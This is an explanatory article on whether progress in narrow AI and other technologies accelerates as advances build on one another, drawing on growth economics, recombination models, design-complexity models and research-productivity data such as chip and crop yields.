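# Does progress in narrow AI speed up as advances build on one another?

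## What it means for advances to accumulate and for progress to accelerate

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI) means a system built to do one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising images. Like most technologies, narrow AI improves by building on earlier work. The developers of a chess engine, for example, keep most of the search methods, code and test positions they inherit and change one part at a time. How this affects the pace of improvement is disputed, for older technologies as much as for AI. Each advance might bring the next one sooner, or it might use up one of the easier opportunities, so that the next takes longer. The two effects might also roughly cancel, in which case improvement would continue at the same percentage every year.

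### What counts as narrow AI

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example of specialised AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that this kind of specialisation made progress tractable, and describes a clear trend since then towards general-purpose systems, which do many kinds of task.

The border between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, can be classed as either. Morris and colleagues, whose scheme *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises, count protein structure prediction as a narrow, clearly scoped task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to other tasks, including peptide design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel,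 whose criticism *Defining AI Agents* also reports, would replace the two categories with five degrees of generality, one of which covers a family of related tasks such as board games.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines a system as narrow if people have to re-tune it whenever its setting changes in a way that matters, regardless of how many tasks it performs. This definition makes most large language models narrow too. The need for re-tuning is a reasonable thing to care about, but a task-based definition is better suited to studying rates of improvement, because a system with one task usually has an obvious measure of performance, such as a chess rating or an error rate on a fixed set of pictures. Under the task-based definition, findings about language models are findings about general-purpose AI and may or may not carry over to narrow systems.

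### Accumulation and acceleration

A cumulative advance is an improvement that uses earlier improvements and that nobody could have made, or made as easily, without them. The open-source chess engine Stockfish has a long record of such advances, with frequent updates between 2013 and 2024. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tracked its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it needs to reach a fixed level of play. Efficiency rose gradually, with small fluctuations, apart from one sharp jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting connections between simple units). The small gains built on Stockfish's own code, but the jump drew on decades of neural-network research, most of it done outside chess, so a cumulative advance can build on work from other fields.

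Acceleration here means a rise over time in the yearly percentage rate of improvement. Steady exponential growth doesn't qualify, because its percentage rate stays constant even as the yearly gains get larger. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year gains 10 in the first year and about 26 in the eleventh. People often call this speeding up, since the curve bends steeply upwards on an ordinary graph.

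Percentage growth depends on the choice of scale, which is a problem when measuring AI progress. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points corresponds to an expected score ratio of ten to one. Suppose an engine gains 40 points every year. The gain shrinks each year as a percentage of its rating, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows by a steady 26% a year. The same history looks like a slowdown on one scale and steady exponential growth on the other. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that for some measures of efficiency it is unclear whether to use the number itself, its logarithm or its exponential.

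### Reuse, effort and pace

People who say that advances in AI build on one another may mean that later advances use earlier ones, that earlier advances reduce the work needed for comparable later ones, or that the amount of progress per calendar year increases. Any one of these claims can be true of a technology while another is false.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, makes the separation precise. It calls the reuse of earlier work cumulative deepening and sets two conditions for it. Each achievement must be harder than the one before, measured from the original starting point, and the products of earlier stages must reduce the work that each new achievement takes. In chess engines, for example, building a table of perfect play for endings with few pieces takes an enormous computation, but looking up a position in the finished table takes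 almost none.

His simplest case is a toy problem in which a machine reads a string of ones and zeros that grows by one digit each round, and must report each time whether the number of ones is odd or even. If the machine starts afresh each round, a string of n digits takes n + 1 units of work. If it keeps its last answer and its place in the string, it only has to read the new digit, which takes 2 units. Over a hundred rounds, reuse reduces the total from 5,150 units to 200. The savings grow with each round, but the work needed for the next round stays at 2 units.

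More generally, let D be the work an achievement would take from scratch and S the work that inherited products save. The work actually required is D − S, which falls from one advance to the next only if S grows by more than D does. A rich stock of reusable methods shows that S is large, but it does not show whether S is growing by more than D, and therefore whether advances are taking less work.

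Sunehag says a system shows positive recursive gain if it helps to produce a successor for which the next improvement of similar size takes less work, or which can achieve a bigger improvement with the same resources. An ordinary chess engine or image classifier does not qualify, because people do the work of improving it. The work needed for similar improvements can also be compared over time in a research community. There, Sunehag allows that shared methods can save work in every round of innovation while comparable innovations still take more work from one round to the next.

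The pace of progress per calendar year also depends on how much work gets done in a year. Suppose one advance takes 100 researcher-years and the next, comparable one takes 150. If 50 researchers work on the first and 100 on the second, the first takes two years and the second takes a year and a half. Progress has sped up even though the work has become harder. Sunehag makes this point about society at large, where printing, digital networks and more contributors can outweigh rising difficulty. He cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort has risen across a range of industries while research productivity (the percentage improvement per unit of effort) has fallen. Sunehag's paper consists of definitions and proofs, so it shows that these combinations are possible but has no estimate of how often each occurs.

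### The idea production function

Economists put the same distinctions into one equation, the idea production function, which gives the rate of new advances from research effort and the stock of earlier ones. Charles Jones introduced this version in 1995 to study the productivity of whole economies, and Erdil and colleagues apply it to single technologies, Stockfish among them. In the notation of Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, with a constant added for scale and L for research effort, it reads:

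dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

- A is the stock of earlier advances. In practice researchers measure it by how good the technology has become.
- dA/dt is the amount added to that stock per year.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) gives the return on adding effort at one moment. At λ = 1, twice the researchers make twice the advances; at λ = 0.5 they make only 1.41 times as many, because they duplicate one another's work.
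- φ (phi) gives the effect of the existing stock on the next advance.

The dispute is mostly about the value of φ. If φ is above zero, each researcher produces more new ideas as the stock of ideas grows. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) calls this the "standing on shoulders" effect. If φ is below zero, each researcher produces fewer as the stock grows. Jones compares this case to fishing in a pond with 100 fish, where every catch makes the next one harder.

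Acceleration, however, concerns percentages, and to get the percentage rate one has to divide both sides by A:

yearly growth rate = θ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

Earlier advances help researchers whenever φ is above 0, but because the exponent on A has dropped by one, they raise the growth rate at fixed effort only when φ is above 1. The table shows the effect of doubling A while L stays the same.

| φ | New advances per year, compared with before | Yearly growth rate, compared with before |
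|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 times | 0.25 times |
| 0 | 1.00 times | 0.50 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 1.2 | 2.30 times | 1.15 times |

In the row for φ = 0.5, earlier advances help researchers make new ones, so they make 41% more advances a year once the technology has doubled. But because the technology is now twice as good, 41% more is a smaller share of it, and the growth rate falls to 0.71 of its earlier value. Starting from growth of 10% a year, the first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 years. At φ = 1 each doubling takes 7 years, which is steady exponential growth. At φ = 1.2 growth is 15% faster after each doubling, and the first three doublings take 6.5, 5.6 and 4.9 years. If doubling times kept shrinking this way, A would become infinite after 50 years, so a value above 1 can describe a technology for a while but hardly forever.

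Research effort seldom stays fixed, though. If it grows at a rate n, there are two forces on the growth rate. Rising effort pushes it up by λn a year, and when φ is below 1 the growing stock pulls it down by (1 − φ) times the growth rate itself. The growth rate settles where the two are equal:

settled growth rate = λn / (1 − φ)

With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and effort growing at 4% a year, the formula gives growth of 8% a year. The result is sensitive to λ, the exponent on research labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also sets φ at 0.5 but sets λ at 0.4, both in line with its survey of existing estimates. Using that λ, with the other values unchanged, gives 3.2%. In either case, if effort stops growing (n = 0), the growth rate gradually falls towards zero.

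Growth may also approach the settled rate from below. With the same values (λ = 1, φ = 0.5, n = 4%) and growth starting at 2% a year, the push from rising effort is stronger than the pull, and growth climbs to 4% after about 27 years. Progress has accelerated, but research effort has tripled over the same years, so each unit of effort yields a third less improvement than at the start. An observer who looked only at the performance curve could easily attribute the speed-up to accumulated knowledge when larger research budgets had caused it.

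### What the equation leaves open

The stock of advances can also enlarge the budgets. Better technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) keeps this apart from the direct effect of inherited knowledge, the effect with research spending held fixed, which may be positive or negative. The total is the sum of both. A direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect one of 0.6, for instance, would add up to 1.1, although nobody's research had become any easier in percentage terms. (AI systems that do research themselves would open another such channel, one which Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues could overcome diminishing returns.)

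φ is also a net figure, the help from earlier advances minus the loss of easy opportunities, so it can't show how large either one is on its own. The estimate can be low or even negative when engineers rely heavily on earlier work, if few easy opportunities remain.

The equation is hard to estimate because research effort can be counted in different ways. Erdil and colleagues point out that for a chess engine, one could count only the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows far faster than the broad one, so the estimate of φ depends on which count is used. They also found that in practice there may be no available measure of effort that improves the equation's fit to the data, in which case the data can't show which measure to use.

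Computing power makes this worse. It is a research input, because researchers use it to run experiments, but more or faster hardware can also improve a system's performance without any new idea. AI Impacts, a research group, has proposed measuring how much of the yearly improvement in a single area of narrow AI came from hardware and how much from software. For general-purpose models, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the earlier gains to larger models, more data and more computing power in training, with newer techniques contributing a growing share since January 2025.

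Some argue that accumulation speeds progress up because each new method gives later researchers more to reuse and combine. Others argue that rising difficulty offsets this, so progress holds steady or slows unless research effort keeps growing. A third view is that machine learning advances mainly through computing power, so its pace depends more on developers' spending than on their accumulated knowledge.

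## The case that accumulated advances speed progress up

The case for acceleration starts from the idea that people invent new things by combining existing ones. A larger stock of methods and devices gives inventors more to combine, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the stock does.

### Ideas made from pairs of ideas

In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on this idea. He compares inventors to an agricultural research station, which crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A new variety can then serve as a parent itself.

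A ideas can form A(A − 1)/2 different pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 20 ideas give 190. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Each new idea can pair with every existing one, so the 11th idea adds 10 pairs and the 1,001st adds 1,000. The number of larger combinations grows even faster. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, 266 ideas allow about 10^80 combinations of any size, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

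Most combinations are useless. The essay works through an example in which only 1% of pairs succeed. A stock of 100 ideas has 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas have 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and these yield another 61. The stock grows by 49% in the first round and 41% in the second. Continuing the calculation gives growth of about 50%, then about 90%, then more than 200%. Growth eventually accelerates because each new idea can be paired with more existing ideas than the last one could. At a 1% success rate, an idea added to a stock of 100 yields about one new idea, and an idea added to a stock of 1,000 yields about ten.

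Weitzman didn't think this could go on for ever. He held that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn a flood of possible ideas into usable ones. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out his mechanism in equations, the central one of which is:

new ideas per year = H · π(R/H)

Here H is the number of new pairs, R is the research budget, and π(x) is the chance that a pair becomes a useful idea when x is spent on it. That chance rises with x, but with diminishing returns. For illustration, let R = 100 and π(x) = x/(1 + x).

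| New pairs | Spending per pair | Chance of success | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 91% | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 100 |

Going from 10 pairs to 100 produces more than five times as many ideas, but going from 10,000 to a million adds almost none, because the budget is then what limits output. From then on, new ideas rise in proportion to research spending. Weitzman assumes society spends a constant share of its output on research, and since new ideas raise output, the economy settles into steady exponential growth.

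The changeover can be abrupt. If each test in the essay's example cost $1 million, the whole output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That would be more than enough for the 1.6 million new pairs in one round, but not for the 153 million in the next.

This makes Weitzman an awkward ally for anyone who expects lasting acceleration. His model speeds up while untried combinations are scarce and stops speeding up once they are plentiful. He also considered what happens if the combining itself changes. As the essay reports, growth can come to a halt if ideas become harder to combine, and it can become infinite if they become easier. (AI might help with the search, a possibility that Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, take up.)

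### Circuits built from circuits

Weitzman's equations treat all ideas as alike, but a computer experiment by Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, follows individual inventions. The inventions are logic circuits, which turn one set of ones and zeros into another. Arthur explains in *An Experiment in Evolution* that he and Polak used circuits because a computer can check a circuit exactly, whereas it would struggle to judge whether some mixture of papermaking and the Haber process did anything useful.

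Each run normally starts with a single component, a NAND gate, which outputs zero only when both its inputs are one. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks up to 12 components at random from those available and wires some of them together.
2. It compares the outputs of the new circuit with a list of goals, such as adding two binary numbers of a given length.
3. It keeps the circuit if it comes closer to a goal than earlier circuits did, or does the same job more cheaply.
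4. It seals the circuit as a new component for later use. If the circuit improves on an old one, it takes the old one's place in every larger circuit that contained it.

Later advances can build on partial successes. In one run, the program kept a circuit that added two 2-digit numbers correctly except for the lowest digit. A later circuit used that circuit as a part and corrected the error.

Some runs of the basic design produced circuits that add two 4-digit binary numbers within 250,000 steps. With a shorter list of goals, all relevant to addition, the program found an adder for 8-digit numbers within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with that many inputs and outputs, so blind search would have had practically no chance of finding the adder.

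Arthur and Polak then removed an intermediate goal, the full adder, from the short list. A full adder adds two binary digits and a carry, and is a natural part of any larger adder. Without that goal, the program failed to produce even a 2-digit adder in a million steps. It discarded the components that adder would have required because they were never worth keeping on their own.

This is strong evidence for accumulation, at least in a world like Arthur and Polak's. Inherited parts can save so much work that an advance is out of reach without them. But the result depends on goals that share a regular structure, since a large adder is mostly small adders repeated. When Arthur and Polak used random input-output tables as the complicated goals, the program often failed to reach them.

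The experiment is weaker evidence for acceleration. Arthur and Polak report a slow start followed by bursts. For example, after a run found a circuit for "or" with two inputs, versions with three, four and five inputs came soon after. But they don't estimate whether the average percentage rate of improvement rose, and a steady average rate could also produce bursts.

### When growth becomes faster than exponential

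Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, modelled the growth of culture, including poems, musical works and scientific discoveries. They concluded that culture grows exponentially only if existing culture makes people more creative, and that transmission alone isn't enough. If everyone passed on everything they knew but a fixed population went on creating at a fixed rate, culture would grow by the same amount each year. They also suggest that a rise in individual creativity came first in human evolution, since an ability to copy is of little use until there is something to copy.

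Exponential growth therefore already requires new ideas to come faster as the stock of ideas grows. For the growth rate itself to rise, φ in the idea production function must be above 1. If new ideas rose with the square of the stock, as the number of possible pairs of ideas roughly does, φ would be 2. With research effort held fixed, each doubling of the stock would take half as long as the one before.

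A growing number of pairs justifies such a value only if the share that turn out useful doesn't fall much as the stock grows, and the capacity to test pairs keeps up with their number. The size of the improvement from each idea matters too, because a hundred new ideas may improve a technology less than ten earlier ones did. Theories of recombination need not predict acceleration. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) also treats invention as the combination of existing ideas, but derives steady exponential improvement.

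### A century of information technology

The best historical evidence for acceleration comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It uses six long data series that Koh and Magee assembled in 2006, which measure performance and performance relative to cost in data storage, data transmission and calculation. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Nagy and colleagues used only points that beat every earlier record, so missing data on lesser machines did not affect the analysis.

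Koh and Magee had fitted steady exponential growth to each series. Nagy and colleagues fitted a more flexible curve, which amounts to this rule:

yearly growth rate = b · y^c

Here y is performance, and b and c are constants estimated from the data. If c is zero, growth is exponential. If c is above zero, the growth rate rises as the technology improves, and the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × c years each year. For example, a c of 0.1 would shorten the doubling time by about 25 days each year.

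In all six series, c was positive and statistically significant. This is inconsistent with steady exponential growth, the usual description of progress in computing.

However, the data don't show what kind of acceleration took place. With c above zero, performance eventually becomes infinite, which is physically impossible, so the pattern must break down at some point. Nagy and colleagues therefore tried other curves, including one with two periods of steady exponential growth at different rates. On a score that penalises extra parameters, this curve did better than the accelerating one in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to choose between them.

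If knowledge feeds on itself, the growth rate should keep rising, whereas a single change of pace could have an outside cause, such as a war or new funding. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, saw a major break in the trend of computing speed around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues warn against reading their own estimated breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they note that fits to past data may predict the future badly.

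More basically, none of the six series includes research effort. Far more people worked on computing in 2000 than on mechanical calculators in 1900, so the growth rate could have risen without any contribution from accumulated knowledge. The shape of the curve also does not establish its cause. In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues derive the same family of curves without pairing ideas. They assume instead that an innovation arrives when the last of its many requirements is complete. Improvement can then be faster than exponential, exactly exponential or slower, depending on how the completion times are distributed.

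The series also measure hardware, and they follow each job across several replacement technologies. They are good evidence that progress in a broad field can accelerate over a century, but only indirect evidence about a single narrow AI system or about progress between one replacement and the next.

### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, makes a far broader claim, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He sees technology as continuing biological evolution and holds that evolutionary processes in general speed up. His example in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) is the computing speed that $1,000 buys. He says it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second, and that by 2000 the industry was adding another million every day.

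The example is weaker than it sounds because it compares amounts rather than percentages. A quantity growing at a steady 50% a year would go from one unit to adding a unit a day in about 17 years, without any rise in its percentage growth rate. Kurzweil does make the stronger claim about computing, that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. Nagy and colleagues also fitted that curve, and it scored worse than their own accelerating curve in four of the six series, though again not by enough to rule it out.

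History as a whole has no measure equivalent to instructions per second, so the broader claim rests on lists of milestones in which the gaps shrink towards the present. The main objection is that the choice of milestones can create the pattern. If a historian picks ten events from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before that and ten from the nine millennia before those, the gaps will shrink towards the present whatever actually happened. The same method used in 1900 would have shown them shrinking towards 1900. People may well choose roughly this way without meaning to, because recent events are better documented and look more distinct. For example, the personal computer and the web count as two milestones, while a thousand years of improvements in farming may count as one.

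Fixing the rules in advance can reduce this problem but hardly remove it. *A reconstruction of the time series of global technology* (Paradiso, 2023) extends a list that the historian Samuel Lilley published in 1948. Lilley scored each of more than 200 inventions from 0.1 to 1 for its effect on industry and added up the scores. Paradiso's additions include 26 inventions from the 1960s, 25 from the 1970s, 37 from the 1980s and 45 from the 1990s, which looks like acceleration. He finds that the growth rate of his series changes at about the same times as the growth rate of world output per person, so the list is probably not arbitrary.

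Lilley named omissions, dates and scores as possible sources of error. He argued that omissions would distort the series only if they clustered in particular periods, which he thought very unlikely. Critics of milestone lists suspect that omissions do cluster in the distant past. Recent inventions can be missed too. Paradiso found that Lilley had left out important inventions from the last years of his series because their importance became clear only decades later. Since errors are possible in both directions, milestone counts are poor evidence for or against acceleration.

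### Shared building blocks in machine learning

Recombination is unusually easy in software because copying a component takes almost no effort. Teng, an economist at Yale, gives the example of programming, where developers build new applications from reusable libraries of code. Machine learning researchers also share code, public datasets and pretrained models, which are neural networks already trained on a large body of data and released for others to adapt.

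Suppose a hospital team wants a system that detects one disease in X-rays. Starting from nothing, the team would have to write the training software, design a network and collect enough labelled images to teach it everything, including how to recognise edges and shapes. Instead, the team can use shared software, download a network that already recognises edges and shapes, and train it further on a much smaller set of X-rays. The resulting system is still narrow, but other people did most of the work needed to build it.

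Supporters of this view add that an improvement in one system can spread to others. A better image network can improve the X-ray system and systems that inspect factory parts or identify birds, much as a better circuit in Arthur and Polak's experiment improved every circuit that contained it. The spread is slower in practice because each team has to retrain and test its own system. Developers also borrow methods from other fields, as when Stockfish's developers adopted neural networks in 2020 and the engine's efficiency jumped. On this view, a narrow field with few researchers can improve quickly by drawing on work from other fields.

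The argument explains well why a new narrow system can start from a high level, but it is less convincing about why progress would keep accelerating. Suppose shared parts cut the time to build a useful system from 24 months to 6. If each comparable improvement after that also takes 6 months, the pace has risen once and then stayed level. For acceleration to continue, the times would have to keep falling, to 5 months and then 4. Shared parts would have to keep removing more of the remaining work, and some of that work, such as labelling X-rays or checking the system on patients, is specific to the task.

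### What the view predicts

The strong version of this view predicts that the yearly percentage rate of improvement will rise even if research inputs stay fixed. In Weitzman's milder version, the rate rises while researchers can test promising combinations about as fast as they appear, then depends on how quickly research budgets grow. A fair test of either version needs data on both research inputs and performance.

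For narrow AI, the strong version has some more specific consequences:

- Comparable improvements should take less researcher time, computing power and data as a field matures.
- Methods that people developed separately should keep most of their benefit when combined. If they mostly duplicate one another, the number of possible pairs greatly overstates the number of useful ones.
- Among fields with similar research inputs, those that can draw on more shared code, data and models should show a larger rise in their rate of improvement.

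The strong version of the claim is wrong for any technology that improves at a steady rate while its research inputs multiply, no matter how much its developers reuse earlier work.

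## The case that rising difficulty cancels the benefit

Recombination gives inventors more and more to try, yet many technologies improve by about the same percentage each year, and their developers often have to spend more on research to maintain that rate. People who doubt that accumulated advances speed up progress explain this in different ways. Some engineers derive a steady rate of improvement from recombination itself. Economists who measure research effort find that each researcher contributes a smaller percentage improvement as a technology matures. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher, argues that AI developers end up discarding much of the expertise they build into their systems because methods that rely on more computing power eventually perform better.

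### A steady rate from combining ideas

Basnet and Magee start from the same premise as Weitzman. In their model, inventors combine "operating ideas", which are ways of putting a natural effect to use. One such idea is to carry light along a glass fibre, which works because light that strikes the inside wall at a shallow angle bounces back. Designers in any field can borrow this idea, and they have used it in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting.

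In the models where progress accelerates, inventors can try every possible pair of ideas. Basnet and Magee instead assume that each idea takes part in about one attempt per year. A pool of 1,000 ideas then gets 500 attempts, although it contains 499,500 pairs. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the pool gains 125 ideas, or 12.5%. The next year there are 1,125 ideas, about 562 attempts and about 141 successes, which is 12.5% growth again. In general, the pool grows at a rate K = ln(1 + P/2), where P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and K is 0.118 when P is 0.25.

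If inventors can't reuse the same basic idea indefinitely, they can run out of new combinations. Ten basic ideas allow at most 1,023 distinct combinations, and 20 allow about a million. Once the combinations run out, growth stalls until scientists discover a new basic idea. In simulations that began with only five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, the pool of ideas grew at about a third of the normal rate. Starting with 20 basic ideas prevented this slowdown, at least for the length of the simulation.

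All fields draw on this one pool, so some other factor has to explain why computers improve so much faster than engines. Basnet and Magee propose two properties of the design itself:

yearly rate in a field = K × scaling ÷ interactions

Scaling is how strongly performance responds to a change in some key dimension. A blast furnace's capacity grows with its volume, while its cost grows roughly with its surface area, so a furnace 10% larger in each dimension gives about 10% more capacity per dollar, a scaling value of 1. Transistors improve as they shrink, because smaller ones switch faster and fit more densely. Shrinking them by 10% in each dimension raises computing per unit of volume by about 37%, a scaling value of 3.

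The interaction value is the number of components that a typical change affects, including the changed component, so its minimum is 1. With K at 0.118, a field with a scaling value of 3 and an interaction value of 1 doubles its performance every two years. Swapping the two values increases the doubling time to about 18 years. Both fields improve at a constant percentage rate as long as the pool also grows at a constant percentage rate.

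The evidence is stronger for the interaction factor than for the scaling factor. In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), Basnet and Magee used the text of four decades of patents to estimate interactions, and found that fields with more interactions improve more slowly. For scaling, they compare only integrated circuits and combustion engines. Integrated circuits improve about seven times as fast and have a scaling value at least three times as large, but Basnet and Magee acknowledge that two data points aren't a rigorous test.

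The steady rate also assumes that the number of attempts grows as fast as the pool. If inventors in the example above could only ever make 500 attempts a year, they would add 125 ideas every year, and growth would fall from 12.5% to 6.25% by the time the pool had doubled. Basnet and Magee say that growth would be "choked off" without more attempts, and they point to the long exponential rise in patents, research spending and engineering graduates as support. So steady improvement in their model requires a growing research workforce somewhere in the economy.

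### Why tangled designs improve slowly

The division by interactions comes from McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with a cost. An innovation attempt has these steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it. There are d − 1 of these, so the change affects d components in all.
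3. Draw new costs at random for all d components.
4. Keep the new versions if their total cost is lower than before. Otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest case has one component, whose cost starts at 1. Each attempt draws a new cost uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the developers keep it only if it is lower than the current one. Each gain therefore makes the next harder to find. Half of all attempts will beat a cost of 0.5, but only one in a hundred will beat a cost of 0.01. The average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), which gives 0.1 after 9 attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999, so each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

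Interactions between components make improvement much harder. Suppose every component has already reached a cost of 0.1. A component that affects nothing else improves in one attempt out of 10. If changing it also forces a redesign of one other component, the two new costs must add up to less than 0.2, which happens in one attempt out of 50. If it forces a redesign of two others, about one attempt out of 222 succeeds.

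Over many attempts, cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, and it equals 1 in the examples here. Interestingly, the total number of components doesn't affect the exponent. A machine with a thousand independent parts improves at the same long-run rate as a machine with ten.

The table starts with a team that has already made 1,000 attempts. The middle columns show how long the next two halvings of cost take if the team keeps making 1,000 attempts a year. The last column applies if the total number of attempts doubles every two years instead.

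| Components affected by a change (d) | Cost left after attempts double | Years to halve cost | Years to halve it again | Years per halving if attempts double every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 71% | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 79% | 7 | 56 | 6 |

Improvement slows for every design when effort is fixed, and it slows drastically for tangled designs. Every design improves at a steady exponential rate if effort grows exponentially. Basnet and Magee get constant percentage growth from a power law in the same way, by applying it to an exponentially growing supply of ideas.

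The result also implies that φ in the idea production function equals 1 − γd, if performance is the inverse of cost and effort is the number of attempts per year. That makes φ 0 for the simplest design and −2 when γd is 3. Studies of manufacturing often find that cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which matches a γd of about 3, though production is only a rough stand-in for innovation attempts.

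In a real design, some components have more dependents than others. The component that is hardest to improve then eventually makes up most of the total cost, which stays flat for long periods and occasionally drops sharply. Progress can therefore come in bursts even while its average rate falls, which is another reason not to treat the bursts that Arthur and Polak saw as evidence of acceleration.

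The model probably overstates the difficulty because it treats attempts as blind, whereas engineers learn from failures where to look next. It also holds the basic design fixed. A developer who replaces the design, or finds a way to separate components that used to interfere, can avoid the rising difficulty it predicts.

### Why economists put φ below 1

Charles Jones based his case for a φ below 1 on a mismatch between research effort and growth. If φ were 1, the growth rate would rise with effort. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. Over the same period, growth in total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) fell to a little over half its earlier rate. Duplicated work can't explain this, because even if λ were as low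 as 0.5, a 23-fold increase in effort should have raised growth almost fivefold.

Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose each technological step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If the number of inventors doubles every century, society keeps advancing one step per century. If the number stops growing, the next step takes two centuries and the one after that takes four.

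The work might get harder for several reasons. Easy opportunities run out, and a better product is harder to beat, as in McNerney and colleagues' model. Accumulated knowledge can also burden newcomers, who have to learn it before they can add to it. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors' age at first patent and the size of research teams have both risen.

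Figures for a whole economy are weak evidence about single technologies, though. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of product, so research effort could rise 23-fold while effort per product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore measured research productivity in individual fields, defining it as the yearly percentage improvement per unit of effort.

They usually measure effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of such workers the money could have hired, even though some of it was spent on equipment.

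Bloom and colleagues' main example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year. They added up research spending at more than two dozen chip firms and equipment makers and found that research effort rose 18-fold by 2014. Since the growth rate stayed level, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. The fall ranges from 8-fold under their narrowest count of industry-wide spending to 26-fold under their broadest. Counting Intel alone would give a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971.

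The table shows some of Bloom and colleagues' other estimates. They report a measure of diminishing returns that equals 1 − φ when λ is 1, and the last column gives the corresponding value of φ.

| Field | Period | Growth in research effort | Research productivity, change per year | Implied φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.8 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | about −5% | −2.4 |
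| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | −6.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | −3.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | 1.9 |

Cotton is an exception when research is counted broadly, and the corn rows show how much an estimate can depend on the definition of research. Chips come closest to steady growth with fixed research effort. Their research productivity fell quickly because effort rose so quickly, and each doubling of the transistor count made further percentage gains only about 15% harder.

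But small differences add up over 43 years. With φ at 0.8 and research effort held at its 1971 level, the transistor count would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014, whereas it actually grew about 3 million-fold.

Medicine is a different kind of partial exception. Bloom and colleagues measured medical output as years of life saved, and effort as the number of publications or clinical trials. For cancer, research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s and then fell. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per clinical trial dropped from more than eight per 100,000 people to just over one. Ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. If so, a young field could accelerate for a while and still face falling research productivity in the long run.

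### What counts as harder

Much of the argument over these findings is about how to measure ideas. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises performance by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Clancy, in a review also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, uses corn as an example. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year, so the yearly growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would say that ideas got harder to find, while others would say that the same effort kept producing the same gain.

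For chips, measuring progress by transistors added rather than percentage growth reverses the conclusion. By the end of the period, the industry was adding about 3 million times as many transistors per chip each year as at the start, with 18 times the effort, so each researcher achieved over 150,000 times as much. Earlier advances clearly helped later researchers, as a φ of 0.8 implies, but not enough to sustain 35% growth without more researchers. Percentage growth is still the right measure for judging whether progress accelerates.

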